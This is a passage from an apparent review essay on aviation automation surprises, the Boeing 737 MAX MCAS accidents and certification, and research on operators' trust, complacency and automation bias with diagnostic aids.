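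But they reported no great difference between the groups in abandoning the take-off, leaving the approach mode or handling the lost signal. Pilots had learned routine tasks from a thousand hours of mostly normal flights. Since they can usually get by with a few familiar methods, they may never discover what they have not learned. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Surveys that ask pilots how well they understand the automation will therefore tend to underestimate the gaps in their knowledge.

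A study of twenty volunteers on one type of aircraft cannot show how common each gap is among pilots in general. The pilots also described how they would abandon the take-off without having to do it, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". Sarter and Woods reply that a pilot who does not expect the levers to move forward is unlikely to think of holding them. That is reasonable, although a pilot who felt the levers push forward might also react quickly.

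### How often surprises happen, and two explanations

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how common automation surprises are in everyday flying. They asked about the last time each pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The answers suggest about three surprises per pilot per year. Nine out of ten did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one reported case led to damage. The researchers estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

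They used the answers to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency account holds that operators who trust a reliable machine too much stop checking it properly. In the *sense-making* account of Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots fit what they see into a frame, which is their current understanding of the situation, and may overlook signs that do not fit. When the mismatch becomes large enough, they are surprised and have to question the frame, adjust it or find another. The frame limits what they can consider, much as an incomplete list of faults limits a diagnosis.

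De Boer and Dekker drew three contrasting predictions from these accounts. If complacency is the cause, a surprise should reduce trust considerably, an alarm or a colleague should often reveal the problem, and pilots should blame too much trust or poor awareness of the situation. If sense-making is the better account, trust need not fall, pilots should often discover the mismatch themselves, and the main cause should be lack of knowledge about the automation. The researchers concluded that the answers favoured sense-making on all three predictions, but each result can be interpreted another way.

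Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust in the automation had not changed, and only 9% reported a reduction beyond the middle of the scale. These were experienced pilots, with a median of 7,500 flying hours. Someone who has about three surprises a year already knows they happen and has little reason to change their opinion after one more. Pilots might also keep their trust in a system once they realise they gave it the wrong instruction. In the US reports, crews used some level of automation to recover in 55% of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell whether they had. Unchanged trust is consistent with pilots having made sense of the surprise, but they may still have trusted the system too much beforehand.

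Most of the pilots (89%) said they had noticed the problem themselves, while 7% credited an alarm and 5% a colleague. None mentioned air traffic control. The wording of the question probably encouraged this result, since pilots who remember exclaiming "What is it doing now?" are remembering a moment when they noticed something. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may also prefer to remember solving a problem alone. In the US reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of cases. When the aircraft had strayed from its course, controllers noticed first in 63%. The US database may contain more cases in which an aircraft visibly went off course, so its figures may not be typical of all surprises. Together, the two sources suggest that pilots discover most surprises themselves, but fewer than 89% of them.

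The evidence on causes is the weakest. Pilots could name more than one cause, and they gave 315 answers about the 180 surprises. The published percentages mix two ways of counting. The 12% for too much trust is a share of the answers (38 of 315). The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the surprises, because 63% of the answers would be about 198 malfunctions, more than the number of surprises. The figures for wrong manual input and lack of knowledge are almost certainly shares of the surprises too, because otherwise only about three answers would remain for all the other causes on the questionnaire.

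| Cause named by pilots | Percentage in the paper | Share of the 180 surprises |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | probably 24% |
| Too much trust in the system | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | probably 19% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 8% | 14% |

When the two causes are counted on the same basis, too much trust leads lack of knowledge by about four surprises, too small a difference to support either account. Pilots' ratings of how often each cause contributes to surprises in general were also close, at 3.1 out of 6 for lack of knowledge and 2.9 for too much trust.

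The conclusion depends on how one reads "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker interpret it as lack of understanding, arguing that aircraft systems are so reliable that a pilot who reports a malfunction has usually misunderstood a system that was working as designed. But a fault that is rare across all flights can still be common among surprises, because surprises are also rare. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year amount to about one in every 110 flights. A fault that occurred once in 200 flights and always caused a surprise would account for more than half of the surprises.

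Trippe and Mauro offer a rough check, having traced 24% of the US surprises with a known trigger to the autoflight system or other equipment. If the Dutch cases were similar, many of the reported malfunctions were indeed misunderstandings or mistaken entries, but a substantial minority were real. The US figure is uncertain because pilots who blamed a component rarely reported what maintenance staff later found. To establish how many malfunctions were real, researchers would have to compare pilots' descriptions with recorded data from the same flights.

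### Looking at the mode and not understanding it

The survey could not show whether pilots had failed to look at the mode display or had looked without understanding it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an eye-tracking experiment that comes closer to distinguishing the two. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded where they looked. The researchers introduced several problems, including false indications on the mode display, and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards.

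Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a study in which researchers put the aircraft in the wrong mode during cruise. The wrong mode had a very similar name to the correct one, but it held the aircraft at its current altitude instead of starting the descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

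This result partly supports both explanations. Seven of the 16 pilots never looked directly at the indication, as one would expect if pilots check a reliable system too little. Telling the other nine to check the display more often would not have helped if they did not know what that mode meant for the descent.

Even eye movements do not fully settle the question. Mumaw and Billman note that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about a radio call or an upcoming holiday. People can also miss something unexpected that they are looking at because they are concentrating on another task. Some of the nine may therefore have known what the mode meant but failed to notice it. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye-tracking with records of what pilots do and tests of what they know.

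Both simulator studies also tested pilots individually, with a member of the research team in the other seat, and a real colleague might have caught some of the mistakes. Jarvis (2017) points out in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most research on monitoring has concerned the pilot who is flying, and very little has examined the second pilot, whose main job is to monitor. In the Dutch survey, few pilots said a colleague had discovered the surprise, but that could also be because colleagues had prevented other surprises from developing.

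### Knowledge gaps in accidents and on ordinary flights

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, industry representatives and researchers, updated the FAA's 1996 report on cockpit interfaces. The group examined accidents, incidents and observations of ordinary flights, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers. It emphasised that automation had contributed greatly to aviation's excellent safety record and that pilots regularly handle malfunctions successfully. But it found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed, and investigators had identified gaps in the crew's knowledge in more than 40%. These gaps included how the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system affect one another, the aircraft's limits, and how to recover from unusual positions.

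These percentages cannot show how much a knowledge gap raises the risk, because many pilots with the same gaps never have an accident. The observations of ordinary flights are more informative. Among crews whose use of automation observers rated as poor or marginal, those who also lacked some relevant knowledge were much more likely to end up on an undesirable flight path.

After the 1996 report, some airlines began to require pilots to call out every mode change. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews could still become confused, even when they made the calls correctly and checked each other. The crews who avoided trouble anticipated what a mode would do and discussed it beforehand in more detail than the procedures required. This agrees with the eye-tracking result, since pilots can read out a mode's name without knowing what it will do next. Several airlines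 told the working group that they had focused too much on naming modes and too little on where the aircraft was going. Observers also considered a lack of anticipation normal and seldom marked a crew down for it.

Trippe and Mauro suggest that to anticipate what an autoflight system will do, pilots need to know what each mode controls, where it gets its information about the aircraft, where it gets its targets, and what it does after reaching a target. At Bangalore, the pilot also had to know that the effect of selecting a lower altitude depended on how close the aircraft was to the previously selected one. Mumaw calls for a "simple but complete" mental model, but exceptions like this make it hard for a model to be both.

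The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback in the longer term. It also asked for guidance on malfunctions that no checklist covers. Airlines keep aircraft in service for decades, so better designs reach pilots slowly, and training has to make up for much of the complexity in the meantime. But training has limits. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, examines an accident for which crews had no suitable training, written guidance or documentation, and for which experience was unlikely to have prepared them.

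Autoflight systems can also hide problems that develop elsewhere in the aircraft. In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, which deals with flying outside the airlines, warned that an autopilot holding a steady heading or altitude can mask ice on the aircraft, uneven fuel in the tanks or a faulty sensor. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the warning but gives no figure for how many accidents began this way. The committee advises pilots to learn their autopilot's limitations and to fly by hand regularly. A pilot flying by hand has to correct for ice or uneven fuel, and so has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

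## The Boeing 737 MAX: a failure state that pilots had not been told about

The pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested could have looked up the autothrottle in a manual, but Boeing had removed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) from the manuals of most 737 MAX pilots. This flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the crew, and it contributed to two crashes within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

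Two American reports explain how this came about. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing had expected pilots to do if MCAS malfunctioned. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, uses internal emails and interviews to trace the decisions behind the design. It is openly critical of both Boeing and the FAA.

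### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to *trim* the aircraft nose-down, so that the aircraft tended to pitch down unless the pilot pulled back. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. When the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

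Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the reading stayed high as the nose dropped, so MCAS kept trimming the aircraft nose-down.

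Such a fault was foreseeable. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. Boeing's earlier MCAS for a military tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The original MAX version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

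A false angle-of-attack reading also affected other systems, because the aircraft's computers use the angle to warn of a stall and to correct the displayed airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted for take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and alerts showed both disagreements. The nose-down trim began only after the crew retracted the flaps.

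The crew therefore saw what looked like a stall, faulty instruments and a trim problem. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS knew of no single fault that would explain all three. An alert called AOA Disagree would have shown that the two sensors differed, although the crew would still have had to work out why the stabilizer was moving. The alert did not work on the vast majority of MAX aircraft. According to the House committee, Boeing knew this and kept delivering them.

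### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with ordinary control movements, and immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. It also assumed that if the nose-down trim continued, pilots would treat it as a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault they already knew, in which the trim motor drives the stabilizer towards its limit. The remedy is to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and autothrottle, move two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, and trim by hand. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots could recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds.

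Boeing's rating did not require a second sensor, so the design relied on the crew's response for protection that a second sensor might have provided. Testing that response realistically was therefore important.

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, because the tests were meant to measure pilots' response to the movement whatever its cause. The pilots therefore got no stick shaker or disagreement alerts. The tests showed how pilots handled an isolated trim fault, whereas the accident crews had to find that fault among several other apparent problems.

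MCAS also behaved differently from a continuous runaway. It trimmed for up to ten seconds, stopped when a pilot trimmed the other way, and started again five seconds later. Each time, a pilot could reasonably have concluded that the correction had worked.

Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot, with help from a colleague, stopped a runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not recognise the fault in time. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA.

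Two test pilots are too few to show how many airline pilots would react slowly, and these two were flying a tightening turn, not climbing after take-off. Still, one bad result in two was a good reason to test more pilots. There was also little evidence for the four-second figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times.

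Some of Boeing's own staff misunderstood how MCAS could fail. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether it was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. When another raised the issue in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, which was untrue. Participants in a meeting that month decided against a redesign, noting that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They did not treat the combined effects as a problem for the crew. The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, later said he had not known that it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result.

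### Why Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX with "Level B" training, which did not require a simulator. A 2013 email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of the existing speed trim function, to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. This email is the clearest evidence that Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS.

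In July 2014, Boeing showed Southwest Airlines two slides that explained what MCAS was for and when it operated. The airline's pilots did not receive this information, and Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from documents it supplied to airlines.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not interview him and found no evidence of whether he knew about the redesign approved that day. A US jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

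The case for leaving MCAS out of the manual depended on an MCAS malfunction looking like a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing had not tested whether it still would with the stick shaker and other alerts operating. Leaving some systems out of a manual can be reasonable, because pilots cannot memorise every function of an airliner and may not need to tell two faults apart if they look the same and have the same remedy.

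### Three flights with the same failure

Knowledge of MCAS alone does not explain which crews survived. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months after the FAA had warned operators of the danger.

| | Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
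|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Information available to pilots | Runaway stabilizer procedure; nothing about MCAS | The same; no record of how the previous crew had coped | FAA directive describing the symptoms and remedy |
| Electric trim | Countered several nose-down inputs | Countered more than 20 inputs, but not the last few fully | Countered the first input only partly |
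| Cutout switches | Used, briefly reversed, then used until landing | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

On the Denpasar flight, the crew countered several inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming nose-down by itself. The captain moved the stabilizer trim switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He moved them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This was in effect an experiment, which showed the crew that using the cutout switches worked but not why the stabilizer was moving.

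A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits this pilot with recognising the problem and telling the crew what to do. The NTSB's account, which relies on the preliminary accident report, does not mention the third pilot. The flight supports Boeing's belief that the runaway procedure could work without knowledge of MCAS, but gives much less support to the belief that an ordinary crew of two would immediately recognise the need for it.

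After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. He did not report the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches. The next day's crew therefore did not learn about the remedy that had saved the flight.

That crew also came close to a solution. After the first two nose-down inputs, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew could not have known that the flaps made the difference. Knowing when MCAS operated could have been as useful to them as knowing that it existed.

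Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. The FAA told pilots to move the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. It did not name MCAS in the directive, but Boeing described the system by name in a message to airlines soon afterwards.

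On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain first trimmed against it about three seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after the movement began. That was three times as long as the guidance allowed for a whole runaway procedure, and his response corrected only part of the movement. After a second MCAS input, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, so they evidently knew of the remedy and saw that it applied.

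But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The cutout switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so the crew had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. The Denpasar crew had countered MCAS's inputs with electric trim before they cut the power. Flight data from the Ethiopian aircraft show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had restored power, probably to relieve the force on the column. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft began its dive.

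The Lion Air 610 crew did not know that MCAS existed and did not connect the symptoms with the runaway procedure. The Ethiopian crew made that connection but could not recover. They needed to know that trimming first mattered and to have enough time and strength to do it. In simulator tests for the Indonesian investigation, the column became "too heavy" to move after only two MCAS activations if the pilot did not counter them. A bulletin that explains the failure can help pilots recognize it but does not reduce the force needed to move the controls.

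### Where investigators placed the emphasis

The House committee mainly blamed Boeing's design and management, along with weak oversight by the FAA. It rejected the suggestion that inexperienced foreign pilots were the main problem. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207. Older 737s did not have MCAS, so total hours are a poor guide to how well these pilots could have understood it.

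In a 2019 report, the NTSB focused on Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about how pilots would react. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that crews had not reacted as assumed. He emphasised that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report did include the points that designers should limit the consequences of human error and that pilots' responses differed on all three flights.

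Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022, and a dispute over the pilots' actions followed. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the report confirmed that design and certification mistakes had created the conditions for the crash, but it ignored the pilots' performance, which some people involved in the investigation thought had played an even greater role. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, said the bureau had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders.

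Ethiopia left the US comments on the draft out of its report, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB press release, 2022). In a 2023 release, the NTSB said the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and objected to several findings. Neither party was wholly detached, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country where the aircraft was designed and certified.

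Design deserves more weight, because without MCAS neither crew would have had to fight repeated nose-down trim. The US objection can still be valid, because to prevent a similar accident, investigators need to know why a crew that had used the right switches later switched them back. The pilots may not have known that they should trim first, may have forgotten under stress, or may have been physically unable to keep holding the nose up. Each possibility calls for a different change to training or design.

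### What had changed by 2026

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and let it return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. These changes make safety depend less on what pilots know about MCAS, but the FAA also required simulator training that covered it, to give pilots the knowledge they had lacked.

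In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a fault might set off, to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, and to inform foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its certification rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots see which action to take first, and then to require these tools on airliners.

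A US law passed in 2020 addressed some of the same problems by adding requirements for safety assessments and human factors evaluations. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the largest MAX, the MAX 10, became the first commercial aircraft certified under the law's full requirements on 20 October 2026. The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system meant to deal with the sensor problem behind both crashes. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have a system for handling false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. On the Denpasar flight, the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, had operated from take-off to landing.

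These requirements address much of the failure that caused the accidents. They are narrower than the NTSB's call for diagnostic tools on airliners in general, and certifying one model does not show that the FAA has carried out all seven recommendations. Airlines have until October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash, to update the MAX aircraft already in service.

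## Trust and reliance when the operator cannot tell which cases will fail

The Lion Air pilots could neither trust nor distrust MCAS, because they had never heard of it. More often, operators know that a machine can fail but not which cases it will get wrong. A driver may have read that the car does not brake for every obstacle, and a plant operator may know that a diagnostic program is good but not perfect. Each has to decide case by case whether to step in, based on how much they trust the machine in general.

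### Trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could be harmed. They distinguish trust from reliance because trust is only one of the things that affect whether people use a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller but be too busy to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator confident in their own skill may work by hand even though they trust the machine.

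In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* as relying on automation too much and *disuse* as neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the people who have to work with the result. Operators are then left with whatever tasks were not automated, a problem Bainbridge also criticized.

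Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If only one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, 1,000 checks produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who has silenced ten false alarms has good reason to doubt the next, even though the maker can truthfully call the detector 99% accurate. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often cause this problem by setting the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

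Operators can also misjudge manual control. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes of both problems a failure to notice that automated and manual control are both available, and a wrong estimate of the value of either. An operator can therefore misuse a machine by underrating their own ability as well as by overrating the machine's.

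An operator can misuse a machine without being careless. One who knows only its average accuracy may do best to accept every answer, including the wrong ones.

### Trust that matches the average

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. They add that trust varies in *resolution*, meaning how finely it distinguishes levels of capability, and in *specificity*, meaning whether it applies to a particular function or mode and changes with the situation. A person whose trust has low specificity trusts every part of the system to the same degree in every situation.

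A driver's trust can match a driver-assistance system's overall reliability and still be far too high in some situations. In a hypothetical example, a car with such a system comes up behind 99 moving vehicles for every stationary one. The system responds correctly to 99% of the moving vehicles but only 10% of the stationary ones, so it is right about 98% of the time. A driver who is 98% confident in the system is therefore calibrated to its overall reliability, but has the same confidence behind a stationary vehicle, where the chance of a correct response is 10%. Stationary vehicles make up only 1% of the encounters but account for nearly half of the failures.

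A driver who knew both figures would do much better, but would still be 99% confident in the system during the few encounters with moving traffic that it is about to get wrong. Any confidence above zero is too high in a case that will fail. More detailed knowledge reduces the number of cases in which the driver is overconfident, but only complete knowledge of the error boundary would eliminate them.

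How specific people's trust in automation can be depends on what they base it on. Lee and See distinguish *performance*, which is what the automation has done so far; *process*, which is how it works; and *purpose*, which is what its designers built it for. A record of good performance mostly supports an overall estimate of reliability. A driver who also knows that the system discounts radar echoes from stationary objects has a reason to trust it less behind a stopped lorry, even if they have never seen it fail there.

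Operators can more easily judge when to rely on a machine if the difficult cases look different. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people supervise a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves, some of which had obstacles in the way. A success scored 3 points, a failure lost 4 and stepping in scored 0, so supervisors did best to let the robot proceed whenever its chance of success was above 4/7, or about 57%. From people's choices, the researchers estimated that most were more likely to step in when their trust was low, particularly at the obstructed shelves. They also estimated that the robot could raise trust by asking for help with those shelves. They modelled trust as either high or low and estimated it from the interventions it was meant to explain, although the estimates did follow people's own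 ratings. The supervisors could also see the obstacles, whereas a wrong diagnosis from a computer usually looks just like a right one.

### The complacency loop

Researchers use two terms for relying too heavily on a machine that usually works. *Complacency* is checking an automated process too little. *Automation bias* is letting a computer's advice replace a proper look at the evidence, which can lead to a *commission error*, in which the operator follows wrong advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the two in a 2010 model that treats both mainly as effects of attention, shaped by the person, the situation and the automation.

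*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops through which experience could change how much an operator trusts and checks an aid. In the first, the aid gives good advice, so the operator trusts it more and spends less effort on checking. When nothing bad happens, the saved effort acts as a reward and the operator checks even less. In the second, the operator sees the aid fail, trusts it less and goes back to checking.

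The second loop can only start if the operator notices a failure, and an operator who seldom checks will notice fewer. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses and ten are wrong. An operator who checks every one finds all ten. An operator who checks a random tenth will find one on average, and has about a 35% chance of finding none. If that operator counts the unchecked diagnoses as correct, the aid will seem right 99.9% of the time, on average, instead of 99%. Counting only the checked diagnoses would avoid this mistake, but few people keep such a tally. A failure that soon causes visible trouble will also correct the impression, so the loop is most dangerous where a wrong answer causes harm much later or somewhere else.

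People who are more trusting of automation sometimes detect more of its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but say this needs more research. The result at least makes it risky to predict how an operator will check automation from their general attitude to it.

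### How much checking is enough

An operator is complacent if they check less than they should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers seldom said how much checking was enough. An operator watching several instruments should look less often at the reliable ones. Even an operator who divides their attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would first have to work out how an ideal operator would have behaved.

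Manzey's group replied by building such a standard into their experiments. They analysed every fault in a simulated plant and listed the readings an operator needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, and the hardest also needed two test interventions because different faults could produce the same symptoms. The researchers recorded mouse clicks to measure what share of the necessary steps each person had taken before accepting a diagnosis.

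This answers the charge of vagueness, but it assumes that operators ought to verify everything. Checking takes time, and in one of the experiments the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. Someone who knew that rate would gain from a full check only if the burden of checking was less than about a nineteenth of the harm from following a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told participants to check each diagnosis, though, so those who skipped steps were at least departing from their instructions. In most workplaces nobody has weighed the burden of checking against the expected harm, and people tend to judge an operator's checking by the outcome.

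### Two experiments with a diagnostic aid

For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Valves could leak, stick or become blocked, and sensors could fail. When an alarm sounded, participants had to identify the fault, order the right repair and manually keep the air within limits during the one-minute repair. They also had to log carbon dioxide readings and respond to a signal that appeared about twice a minute.

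The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, one group of 14 continued unaided while the other groups each used one of three aids. All three aids gave the same diagnoses but differed in what they did next. The researchers warned participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Every diagnosis was correct until the end of the fourth block, when the aid misdiagnosed a seventh fault.

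| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the actions, once approved | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

While the aids were right, participants who used them diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with 91% for those working alone. The advantage reversed at the seventh fault, which only one of the 14 unaided participants got wrong, compared with 18 of the 42 who had an aid.

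Lack of checking explains fewer than half of those 18 mistakes. Seven people had skipped at least one necessary step, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Participants who caught the error looked at each reading for much longer than usual, presumably because something did not fit, whereas those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right.

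The second experiment investigated this and also tested the two feedback loops. Its 88 participants were students, and all used the aid that carried out its own repairs. Half saw the aid fail at the start of the session and half did not. Within each half, some participants then received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others received 20. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown.

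Eleven people followed the wrong advice, six of them without checking everything. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only the fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Manzey and colleagues call the other four's error "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it with the airline pilots who looked at a wrong mode without correcting it. Four people is a small sample, and some may have read the flow correctly but later remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. However, only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong advice had similar trouble remembering.

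Nine of the 44 participants who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. An early failure also reduced trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Participants who had seen a failure took 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92.0% for the others, and their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. A manager who surveyed operators' trust would have missed this lasting difference in checking, because the two groups' attitudes were converging.

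The evidence for the first loop is weaker. If each correct diagnosis makes operators slightly more complacent, they should make more mistakes after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among participants who had not seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 did so after 20. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what was predicted. Participants also kept checking the necessary readings throughout the session. In the first experiment, they gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort. Manzey and colleagues point out that complacency may take months or years to develop, and their sessions lasted a few hours. The second loop therefore has good experimental support, but these results do not show that complacency develops gradually,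 although that remains plausible.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

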